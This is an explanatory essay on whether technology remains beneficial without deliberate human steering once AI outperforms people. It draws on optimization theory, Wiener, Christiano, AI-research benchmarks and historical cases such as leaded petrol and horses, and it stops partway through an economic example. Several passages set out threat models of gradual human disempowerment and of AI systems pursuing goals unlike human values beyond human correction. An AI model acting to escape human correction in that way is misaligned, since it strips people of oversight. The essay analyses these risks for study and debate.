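# Does technology stay beneficial without deliberate steering once AI outperforms humans?

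## What exactly is the question?

Over the last few centuries, new technology has on the whole made human life longer and richer. Inventors, firms, buyers, researchers and governments made separate choices for their own reasons. Some of the results did harm, and people noticed much of the harm and repaired part of it. *Unguided development* is technological change of this kind, driven by many separate choices, such as which heater to buy, with no one steering the overall result. *Deliberate steering* is effort aimed at the overall direction, speed or use of technology, such as a treaty banning a class of weapons.

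People have always been the best decision-makers. They designed machines, bought them, complained about them, sued over them and threw them away, so what survived tended to suit people. Artificial intelligence (AI) that did all this better than people would change that. If unguided development has mostly served people so far, the question is whether those good results depended on people being the best decision-makers. If they did, the past gives less reason to expect the same from AI.

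### Three meanings of "without intervention"

People can agree that technology did fine without intervention and mean quite different things. Take a gas heater that leaks carbon monoxide.

"Without intervention" can mean without a central plan, without regulation, or without any human correction. Home gas heaters illustrate the difference. Without a central plan, no ministry decides that homes should have heaters, but the law may still require a flue, and families may still refuse to buy a heater. Without regulation, there is no flue law, but neighbours still warn each other, newspapers report the deaths, and an embarrassed manufacturer redesigns the burner. Without any human correction, nobody notices the deaths and acts on them, and what happens to the heater depends on a process that involves no people.

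Most of the history that optimists have in mind happened without a central plan, and some of it without much regulation. But people corrected problems throughout, because until recently nothing else could. The dispute about AI is whether technology would stay beneficial without deliberate steering in the stricter sense of no human correction. A good record without central planning or much regulation can't settle that.

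Human correction could fade without anyone deciding to abolish it. If an AI shopping agent picks better heaters than the family does, and an AI engineer finds the leak sooner than a human one, it is sensible to hand over the work each time, and eventually there may be little human correction left. Researchers use the term *gradual disempowerment* for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. This need not be bad, since finding a leak sooner is a real gain. Whether the change is good overall depends on what the AI systems doing the correcting would treat as errors.

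### Measuring an optimizer

The term *optimizer* makes "best decision-makers around" more exact. An optimizer is anything that reliably pushes outcomes towards those ranked high by some measure. People, firms, markets and AI systems are all optimizers.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Optimization* (2008), proposed a way to put a number on an optimizer's power, and developed it later that year in *Measuring Optimization Power*. List every outcome that could have happened and rank them all by the optimizer's own preferences. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. A tiny fraction means that the optimizer hit a tiny target. A logarithm then turns the fraction into bits:

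optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 possible designs for a heater and a household ends up with the one it ranks first. That is one in 1,024, or one in 2¹⁰, so the result takes 10 bits of optimisation. With 1,048,576 possible designs, or 2²⁰, getting the best takes 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the result. The measure also applies to results that aren't the best. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), achieving the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good, which is one in 2².

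The measure has known weaknesses. Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so using it means estimating how probable an outcome at least this good was by default, and deciding what "by default" means. It also ignores the resources used, so a brute-force search through every design scores as high as a brilliant guess. Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing by those resources and reserved the word "intelligence" for *efficient* optimization. He also conceded that for nearly all real problems, nobody can calculate the exact figure.

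This measure separates how small a target an optimizer can hit from who chose the target. Suppose the manufacturer ranks the 1,024 heaters by profit and builds the most profitable one. That also takes 10 bits, by the manufacturer's ranking. By the household's ranking, the same heater could score anything from 0 bits (the worst) to 10 (the best). If the two rankings were unrelated, the household would get about 1.4 bits on average, the same as if it picked a heater at random. It would still get about 1.4 bits if the manufacturer searched a million designs, because all the extra optimization would go toward the manufacturer's goal.

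In practice the two rankings overlap a good deal, because families don't knowingly buy heaters that poison them and courts make sellers pay for the harm. Much of that overlap exists because people choose technologies and correct their faults, and the argument about AI is over whether the overlap would last.

### The argument

It has four premises and a conclusion, and each of them faces a different test.

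1. Past technology did people more good than harm. This is a matter of history: whom did it benefit, and who paid?
2. It did so because people selected and corrected it. History bears on this too. Was past technology ever left alone, and what happened when it was?
3. AI will outperform people at selecting and correcting. The tests are whether trial and error still works when AI optimizes better than its correctors, and whether people could keep steering with AI's help.
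4. Nothing ensures that selection run by AI will aim at the same things. Whom would markets serve if human work lost its value? Would governments and culture still answer to people? Does competition favour what people value?
5. So the record alone gives no assurance about what comes next. If that is right, what would deliberate steering require, and could it work?

It follows only that technology's good record stops being evidence that it will stay beneficial once the cause of that record is gone, much as forty years of good reviews are little help in judging a restaurant whose cook has just left. Technology could still go on benefiting people, just as the new cook could be better than the old one.

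People could dispute this argument at several points. Someone might deny that human selection explains technology's good record and credit something else, such as the growth of knowledge or competition between sellers, that might continue no matter who does the choosing. Someone else might accept that explanation but doubt that AI will ever be better than humans at the whole job, as opposed to large parts of it.

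Most of the disagreement is probably over the claim that nothing ensures shared aims. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing large-scale suffering, presents an extreme version of this claim. It argues that making a system more intelligent makes it better at achieving its objectives but doesn't change them. It also argues that human minds are a tiny region in the space of possible minds, so unless designers deliberately give an AI human values, its objectives will very likely have nothing to do with ours. The first half of the argument makes the same point as the heater example. The second half is weaker because it treats an AI's goals almost as a random draw from all possible minds, when in fact companies train AI on human writing and sell it to people who complain if they dislike what it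 does.

Optimists can reasonably reply that ordinary commercial pressure may keep AI aimed at what people want without deliberate steering. A company that adjusts its model to please its customers is making an everyday choice, which counts here as unguided development, whereas a binding rule on what every company's models must do would be deliberate steering. If commercial pressure is enough, most of the worry goes away. Companies do have some reason to get this right, but that falls well short of a guarantee that they will, and the worry depends only on there being no guarantee.

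### Wiener and Christiano

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), worked out part of this more than sixty years ago. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the comfortable belief that people can always interfere with a machine they made. One of its examples is a checkers program that could clearly outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

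Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine. But a fast machine may finish its task long before they do, and then their criticism, even if correct, comes too late to help. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient can have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because no signal reports where the limbs are. In the same way, an off switch is of little help to people who don't know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

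If people can't step in on time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He had the same doubt about science as a whole. Its course is so long that a single scientist sees only a small part of it, and Wiener called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. The essay doesn't consider machines that are better than people in every respect. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, so he wrote mostly about machines that are too quick for their owners.

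Half a century later, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the problem for society rather than for single machines in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014). The first two impacts are economic growth at least ten times faster and a very large fall in human wages. Christiano thought both were fairly likely and good for people on balance. The third is that human values would stop being the only ones shaping the future. Christiano thought this was more speculative than the other two, probably bad, and easier to prevent by coordination, but also the most important in the long run.

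The reasoning starts from the observation that most of what will affect the world over the next fifty years, such as continental drift and bottles filling up landfills, pushes it in no particular direction. Human desires are almost the only exception, because people work towards the particular outcomes they want. Christiano took this as a strong reason for optimism, because it implies that if humanity survives, the world should end up roughly as people want it. This is a very broad version of the claim that human selection explains the good record.

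It also shows where the good record could end. A company such as PepsiCo (Christiano's example) already pursues profit, which hardly anyone values for its own sake. That pursuit stays harmless because the company consists of people, whom the law requires to act in the interest of other people. If management, investment and the design of new machines were automated, the pursuit of profit could continue without them. Human oversight also gets harder as the amount of AI work grows. If 7 billion people had to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, each person, children included, would have to manage a thousand, and at 70 trillion, ten thousand. Christiano expected that AI systems left to themselves would come to outnumber and outperform those under close human management.

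The weakest step is Christiano's opinion that most people don't much care whether those who hold the world's resources share their long-term values, and so wouldn't do much to stop the change. No evidence supports this opinion, and a determined public could prove it wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.

### How far AI has come

Whether AI will outperform people at selecting and correcting technology in general is a forecast. But for one technology, AI itself, people have begun handing this work over to AI and are measuring the handover.

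On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how much its coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step programming work) speed up its own research. According to EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents worked without human help to complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs (watching a model while it learns) and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development", according to Udinmwen, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

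METR, an outside testing organisation, also reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast in public models and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Deciding what to try takes more than the ability to complete a task someone else has set. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of that further ability in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. The humans and AI models being tested only designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same AI programmer ran the experiments for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip. A model's score is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a result, divided by the time the model needed to reach the same result. A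 model that needs 20 hours when the best expert needed 40 scores 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably did beat the best human attempts, but by a very uncertain margin. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, scored about 1.7, but its interval extends below 1, so it may not have beaten the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the leading models' ratio has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. But the quality of the final results, ignoring how much computing they took, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Models are improving much faster at reaching good answers quickly than at reaching better answers. The problems also had quick feedback and clear scores, which much real research lacks.

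TasteVal measures how well a model optimizes for a ranking that someone else supplied. It doesn't test the choice of problem, which is closer to choosing the ranking, and the evidence for AI's ability there is weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, over 92 pairs. They estimate that experienced humans agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared the agents' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The agents matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests score models against human judgement or human work, so a model with better ideas than the researchers would get a lower score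 for them.

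## Was past technology ever left alone, and whom did it benefit?

The argument's two historical premises are that past technology did people more good than harm, and that it did so because people selected and corrected it. The evidence is much stronger for the first than for the second.

### The record in numbers

For most of history, about half of all children died before growing up, according to the estimates collected in Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019). In Sweden between 1750 and 1780, 40% of children died before 15. In Bavaria at around the same time it was about half, and across 17 hunter-gatherer societies the average was 49%. As recently as 1950, a quarter of the world's children died. Now about 4% do, and the rate has fallen in every country. Global life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, and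 falling child mortality accounts for only part of the increase.

Poverty is harder to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as poor in 1820. Moatsos, in *Global extreme poverty*, calculated the cost of a basic diet and a few other necessities separately for each country and year, then estimated how many people couldn't afford them. The share fell from 76% in 1820 to 10% in 2018, but the number of people barely changed (757 million in 1820, 764 million in 2018) because the world's population grew more than sevenfold. The 76% is a rough guess, since Moatsos gave the 1820 estimates for every region the lowest of four quality grades. Evidence for the later decline is stronger. Using the World Bank's line of $3 a day, Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, found that the share fell from around 60% in 1950 to around 10% today.

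Progress has slowed. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) puts deaths of children under five at 4.9 million in 2024. The death rate has dropped by 60% since 1990, but the annual decline shrank from 3.9% between 2000 and 2015 to 1.5% since. Mahler expects extreme poverty to rise to around 15% by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths, and blames conflict, bad economic management and corruption. Most of the children who die have conditions that doctors know how to prevent or treat, so a lack of inventions is not the main problem. A child in the worst-off country is 57 times as likely to die before age five as a child in the best-off one.

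Technology's record is good, but a fair amount of it came from people deliberately steering how technology was used. Cities built sewers, health ministries ran vaccination campaigns, and the World Health Organization coordinated the eradication of smallpox.

In *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, Sullivan and Hickel (2023) looked at wages, heights and death rates in five world regions. They concluded that before the 19th century, unskilled city labourers could usually keep a family of four above the poverty line, except during famines, wars and dispossession. On their account, the spread of capitalism made people poorer and shorter and raised death rates. They argue that conditions began to improve only in the 1880s in north-western Europe and in the mid-20th century in most other places, when anti-colonial and socialist movements redistributed income and set up public services.

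They mainly dispute the claim that 90% of people used to be extremely poor, which relies on national accounts, a poor measure of whether people could get food and shelter. Moatsos priced those necessities and still estimated that 76% were extremely poor, though from weak data. The timing they give for the gains also fits more than one cause, since antibiotics and cheap vaccines spread in the mid-20th century too. But even if most of their history is wrong, nobody in this debate thinks the gains arrived without anyone pushing for them. The dispute is over who deserves the credit, and how much of it belongs to political movements.

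Human choice alone does not explain the record. People were the best decision-makers in ancient Rome and medieval Japan too, yet half their children died. European surgeons bled their patients for almost two thousand years, and neither they nor their patients worked out that it did harm. People also needed to know what was killing them, and that knowledge is mostly recent. This gives some support to optimists who credit the growth of knowledge, because AI should produce a great deal of it. But knowledge can serve many purposes, and people still had to want to use it to keep children alive.

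### Farming

Farming is the oldest large example of a technology that spread even though it seems to have made its users less healthy. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) studied the bones and DNA of 167 prehistoric Europeans. Adult height reflects genes as well as childhood food and illness, and early farmers often had different ancestors from the hunters they replaced. So the researchers predicted each person's height from their DNA and compared it with the height their bones indicated.

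Relative to those predictions, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than people who lived before farming. People then regained about 3.3 cm over the several thousand years to the Iron Age. The sample is small, with only 23 people from before farming. When the researchers allowed more fully for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm and could have been due to chance (P = 0.12).

Other evidence supports this. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses, covering Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, although height stayed level or rose in some regions. Disease probably contributed to the decline. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched the remains of 1,313 people for microbial DNA. The samples cover 37,000 years, but diseases that come from animals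 appear only from about 6,500 years ago, around when keeping livestock became widespread.

Farming made people sicker, but it also let populations grow, and a way of life that supports more people per valley can take over the valley without making any of them better off. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies but also more children, closer together. Their lost height may therefore partly reflect energy that went into reproduction, and not only illness. Planting could be a sensible decision each season, but people had very little chance of correcting the overall result, because no farmer could compare their own height with that of an ancestor forty generations back.

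### Engels' pause

Britain's Industrial Revolution went through something similar, and wage records exist for it. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found that in the first half of the 19th century, output per worker grew while real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. From about mid-century, wages grew in line with productivity. Allen named the period of stagnant wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause?* (2019) quotes Allen's figures for 1780 to 1840, a period longer than most of these workers lived. Over those sixty years, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages rose by 12%, or about 0.2% a year.

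Economic historians disagree about what caused the gap between output and wage growth. Crafts (2022) used newer data in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* and found that labour's share of national income hardly changed. According to ITIF (2020), a think tank that promotes technology, Crafts's figures show that output per worker grew 16% and wages grew 12% from 1770 to 1820, a much smaller gap than in Allen's figures.

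Part of the disagreement comes from two ways of adjusting wages for prices. Suppose cloth gets cheaper while bread doesn't. A weaver's wage now buys more cloth, so it can remain the same share of what the mill earns. But the weaver spends most of it on bread, and is no better off. Crafts found that wages kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers made, but fell behind when measured against the prices of what they bought. On this reading, workers gained little because productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year until 1830, not because capitalists took the gains. *When Did Growth Begin?* offers another explanation, that rapid population growth held wages down.

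If slow technology caused the pause, faster technology might avoid it, and AI would be a reason for hope. If the pause happened because owners kept the gains, faster technology could make it worse. On all these accounts, ordinary workers in the world's most inventive economy gained very little for about half a century.

### Two conditions for shared gains

*Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, argues against what it calls the productivity bandwagon, the belief that higher productivity automatically raises everyone's living standards. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) summarises Acemoglu and Johnson's alternative view that technology brings broad prosperity only if it raises workers' marginal productivity and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

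*Marginal* productivity, the extra output from hiring one more worker, can move in the opposite direction from average productivity. Suppose ten weavers in a workshop make 100 yards of cloth a day, and an eleventh would add another 10. The owner then buys machines that make 200 yards a day and need two people to run them. Average output per worker rises from 10 yards to 100, but a third worker would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise wages to attract one. If the machines instead let each weaver make 20 yards a day, another weaver would add twice as much cloth as before, and owners would compete for weavers.

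Even then, competition between employers may be weak, and workers may need some other way to get a share. Irwin and colleagues argue that hand-weavers had no other way when power looms replaced them. That seems right, since British law banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824 and very few weavers could vote. In 1808 Parliament rejected their request for a minimum wage.

Bargaining power can't fully explain why wages started to keep pace with productivity, because this began around 1850, before most working men got the vote (1867 and 1884) and before unions gained secure legal status (1871). The new railways and engineering works probably also needed a lot of workers, which is the other condition. Anyone who thinks the gains from AI will be shared by default should be able to explain which of the two conditions will hold, and why.

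### Leaded petrol

Wages recovered without anyone getting rid of the power loom. Other harms stopped only when people found them and forced a change. Leaded petrol is a good example of how that works, because almost everything went wrong along the way.

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a rattle caused by fuel igniting at the wrong moment. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1922 a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that the additive could be a serious menace to public health. Gasoline containing it first went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923.

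In October 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, some of them in violent delirium, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned the fuel. In April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, accurately predicted in a talk to engineers that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. The Surgeon General called a conference that May, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, suspended sales.

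An expert committee then spent some months examining drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban and asked for further research. Sales resumed in 1926, and industry paid for most of that research over the next four decades. The leading scientist in this work was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, who held that the body naturally contains some lead, that small amounts do no harm, and that anyone who wanted restrictions should first prove otherwise. This was hard for outsiders to do because Kehoe's laboratory produced most of the data.

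Clair Patterson, a geochemist, broke the deadlock by accident. Patterson had been measuring lead in rocks and meteorites to find the age of the Earth, and kept finding lead from the surroundings in the samples. In 1965 Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The level Kehoe had taken for natural was already a result of contamination. Measurements from Greenland's ice, published in 1969, then showed that lead in the air had risen steeply.

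The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and Ethyl challenged them in court and lost. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Lead ruins converters, so carmakers needed unleaded fuel for reasons that had little to do with lead poisoning. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37%, closely following the fall in petrol lead, which was hard to explain if leaded petrol was harmless. In 1985 the agency ordered a cut of about 90% in the lead allowed in petrol, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

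From the first warning to the first American limits took 51 years, and to the end of worldwide sales, 99. All of the people involved were ordinary humans, with no superhuman opponent to deal with. The delay came largely from the fact that those who profited also ran most of the research. *Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?** makes the general point that fixes of this kind aren't automatic: whoever causes the harm has no incentive to pay for a remedy, because the costs fall on everyone else, so regulators or courts have to compel them. It also points out that standard productivity figures ignore such costs and therefore overstate how much technology has achieved. (Child mortality figures don't have this problem. A child who dies of pollution counts as a death.)

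In the terms of the gas heater example, General Motors optimized well for its own ranking. Its engineers knew that alcohol also stopped engine knock, but the company could make far more money from an additive it controlled.

### Boilers and the ozone layer

Other corrections went better. Steam boilers exploded throughout the 19th century, and in 1865 an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people on the Mississippi. The following year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It inspected the boilers it insured, because preventing explosions meant fewer claims to pay. Public rules came later. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state wrote a boiler code in 1907. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private professional body,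 published its own code, which many states then adopted as law.

The damage from chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, was harder to notice than a boiler explosion because it was invisible and far away. Midgley also helped develop CFCs, as a safe gas for refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, which every member of the United Nations eventually ratified.

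How quickly people correct a harmful technology seems to depend less on how far the harm spreads than on who can measure it and who loses money from the remedy. It took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to a global treaty, but half a century to get from the first warning about leaded petrol to limits in a single country. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. The scientists who found the problem didn't work for those companies. The Bocconi essay suggests that planetary harms like that of CFCs are harder to correct than local ones like that of leaded petrol, because countries have to act together. That is plausible in general and fits climate change, but it doesn't fit these two cases.

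### The case for permissionless innovation

The same history could encourage someone who dislikes regulation. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is a compelling case that one will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they come up. The investor Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology created.

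On this view, boilers show what happens when people can build without asking permission. Some boilers exploded, and then insurers, engineers, courts and customers made them safer. Nobody could have written the 1915 code in 1800, because nobody had the experience yet. A board with the power to forbid dangerous machines might have forbidden steam engines altogether, and people would have lost enormous benefits without ever knowing it. The same applies to much of medicine.

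This is a good argument against demanding proof of safety in advance for everything. It is weaker for leaded petrol, where something close to permissionless innovation occurred between 1926 and 1973 and the market did not fix the problem. The harm was also foreseeable, since there were strong warnings in 1922 and 1925.

Even if Thierer is right about all the history, his argument still relies on people to correct technology, which is what matters most here. An insurer sends someone to inspect the boiler, a jury decides a widow's lawsuit, and customers who hear about the explosion buy from someone else. This correction is decentralised and comes after the fact, but humans still do it. The Bocconi essay also bases its optimism on the fact that "humans learn, adapt, and correct".

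It is hard to find a past technology that humans never corrected. The nearest cases are early farming and leaded petrol. Correction failed for a long time in both, because people couldn't see the harm from early farming and the seller of leaded petrol controlled the evidence, and the harm went on. This fits the claim that human correction explains technology's good record, but it doesn't prove it. These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often uncorrected technology turns out fine. Testing that would require technologies that nobody selected or corrected, and there may not be any.

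### Does a good record promise more of the same?

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against inferring future progress from past progress. He describes a "Panglossian view", named after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that all is for the best. Life has gone from single cells to minds, and in the past few centuries technology and culture have brought longer lives and more knowledge. The Panglossian sees this as good reason to think that evolution, whether of genes, ideas or technology, will keep leading to good outcomes.

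One of Bostrom's two objections is that the past success may have been luck, and that we are badly placed to tell. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone evolves who can think about the question. The inhabitants of the remaining 0.1% would see a long, unbroken history of success, just as we do. This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the evidence is filtered because nobody is around to observe the failures.

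Life might produce observers on 90% of planets under an optimistic theory and on 0.1% under a pessimistic one. An outsider who picked a planet at random and found observers there would have evidence favouring the optimistic theory by 900 to 1. But we could only have found ourselves on a planet with observers, and if there are enough planets, some will have observers under either theory. The probability that an observer sees a successful history is therefore 100% under both theories, so our seeing one doesn't favour either.

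Some philosophers reject this reasoning. They hold that one's own existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers, which would bring back the 900 to 1. Even if the objection is right, it applies only to disasters that would have left no one to notice, such as extinction, and perhaps in part to a nuclear war in the 20th century. It doesn't apply to child mortality. If half of all children had gone on dying, plenty of people would still have been alive to record it, as they were for thousands of years. So the fall in child deaths is still evidence that something went right.

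Bostrom's other objection survives this, and it is the one that most of the paper is about. Even if past progress was close to inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last. Income per person gives an example. For two hundred years it has risen, contrary to the prediction of Thomas Malthus that population growth would eat up any gain. Bostrom explains this by two facts: people want far fewer children than they could have, and human children take a long time to grow up. The economy has therefore been able to grow faster than the population. For beings that could copy themselves in a day, neither fact would hold, and two centuries of rising incomes would say little about theirs. (Bostrom goes on to describe futures in which competition removes everything that people value.)

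Bostrom claims only that agnosticism fits the evidence better than confidence, not that things will go badly. An optimist can reasonably answer that the good trend deserves some trust because it has already survived several changes of conditions, including the arrival of factories, electricity and computers. But people were still doing the choosing and correcting through each of those changes, so the trend's survival is weaker evidence about what happens when they no longer do.

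In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) views the record more sympathetically but ends up with a similar doubt. He notes that science has kept increasing individuals' power to do harm, yet life has become safer over the past four centuries. A common explanation is that people kept "supplying" safety through better norms, institutions and cooperation, fast enough to outweigh the new dangers. If so, safety comes from people's efforts rather than from technology itself, and those efforts can fall short. Nielsen would leave worries about technology in general to future generations but for the prospect of AI far more capable than humans, which could create problems faster than people have ever had to solve them.

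### Horses and farmed animals

So far, technology has benefited people, who also chose it. Animals have lived with human technology for thousands of years without any say in it, so their experience can show how technology affects those who don't choose it.

Railways at first created more work for horses. Trains replaced them on long journeys, but horses still had to carry passengers and freight to and from the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, and kept growing into the 1910s. An observer in 1900 could have pointed out that a century of machines had only increased the demand for horses. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over nearly all of the work horses did, and by 1960 about 3 million horses and mules were left.

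In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human workers might be displaced as horses were in farming, where tractors first reduced and then eliminated the horse's role. The economic historian Gregory Clark described the decline in England in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. Clark wrote that in principle there was always a wage low enough to keep every horse in work, but that wage no longer covered the horse's feed. Clark also pointed out that human workers had so far avoided this outcome, and that unskilled workers had done well out of the Industrial Revolution.

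Farmed animals have had the opposite problem. They are so useful that there are more of them than ever. The world slaughtered roughly 8 billion land animals for food in 1961 and now slaughters more than 80 billion a year, most of them chickens. Breeders also changed the animals. When researchers in Canada raised different breeds on the same feed, a type of chicken from 1957 weighed about 0.9 kg at eight weeks and one from 2005 weighed about 4.2 kg. Chickens that grow this fast are prone to lameness and heart failure. Breeders optimized very successfully for cheap meat, mostly without considering the chickens' welfare.

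Animals have made some gains where people cared about them, but those gains depended on what people chose to do. The European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012, and the number of American horses has recovered to several million, mostly because people enjoy riding them.

The farm comparison is the weaker one for humans and AI, because people breed chickens to eat them and there is no obvious reason an AI system would use humans in a similar way. But it does show that a group can be numerous and economically valuable and still do badly, so being useful doesn't guarantee that people will be fine.

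The horse comparison is closer, since it is about work, but it fails in at least three ways: horses owned nothing, couldn't vote, and couldn't foresee the tractor. A person with savings or shares can get richer as machines take over the work, even without a wage. Citizens can also vote for pensions and unemployment benefits, and they do. And people have been arguing about AI and jobs for decades and have time to prepare.

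These differences are large and may well be enough, but they don't protect everyone equally. Many people own little besides their ability to work. The hand-weavers of 1808 saw what was coming clearly enough to petition Parliament, but they had hardly any property and most couldn't vote, and foresight alone didn't help them.

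## Whom would markets serve if human work lost its value?

Firms make what buyers will pay for, and most buyers get their money from a job, so most people's need to sell their work influences which technologies get developed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP and pay for work at around 60%. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee for their own reasons, and the customer can pay for it because somebody else wants the customer's work. A company developing a better coffee machine therefore builds it for people with wages.

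People influence the economy in two ways. *Explicit influence* works through deliberate acts such as boycotting a company, going on strike or voting. *Implicit influence* exists because firms and governments need people's work and cooperation, and so have reason to keep them fed, trained and reasonably content. It is easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it.

### What a market maximizes

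Economists have a precise version of the claim that markets serve people. According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive market under ideal conditions reaches an outcome that nobody could rearrange to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The conditions are strict. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given, everything people care about must have a market, and everyone must know what they are buying. (Nobody could buy or sell lead-free air in 1950, so leaded petrol didn't meet them.)

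The theorem doesn't cover who gets what. If one person owned everything and everyone else starved, the outcome could still be Pareto efficient, because feeding anyone would leave the owner with less. It doesn't cover invention either. Korinek (2019) points out in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the theorem concerns the allocation of existing resources, so it gives no reason to think that markets will produce the inventions that do society the most good.

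In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi worked out whose interests such a market serves, and by how much. The market's outcome is the same as the one a planner would choose by maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's utility (a number for how well off each person is):

θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + θ₃u₃ + …

Each person's weight θ is 1 divided by their marginal utility of income, the extra well-being they would get from one more dollar. Shoppers keep buying a good until the well-being from the last unit equals its price times their marginal utility of income. Multiplying that well-being by θ therefore gives the good's price for everyone, rich or poor, so a planner using these weights would gain nothing by moving a unit from one person to another.

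Suppose utility is logarithmic, a common assumption under which each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. An extra dollar is then worth 1 divided by income, so a person's weight is their income. Someone who earns $200,000 a year counts ten times as much as someone who earns $20,000.

A market optimizes for what people want, weighted by what they own. Nobody chose these weights or has to approve of them. As long as nearly everyone owns something valuable, namely the ability to work, nearly everyone gets a reasonable weight.

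### A worked example

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and has a fixed amount of land. Workers, who own nothing but their labour, receive 60% of all income, and owners receive the rest. Everyone has logarithmic utility and divides their spending between goods and land in the same proportions. The workers' combined weight is then 60%, and they get 60 units of goods and 60% of the land.

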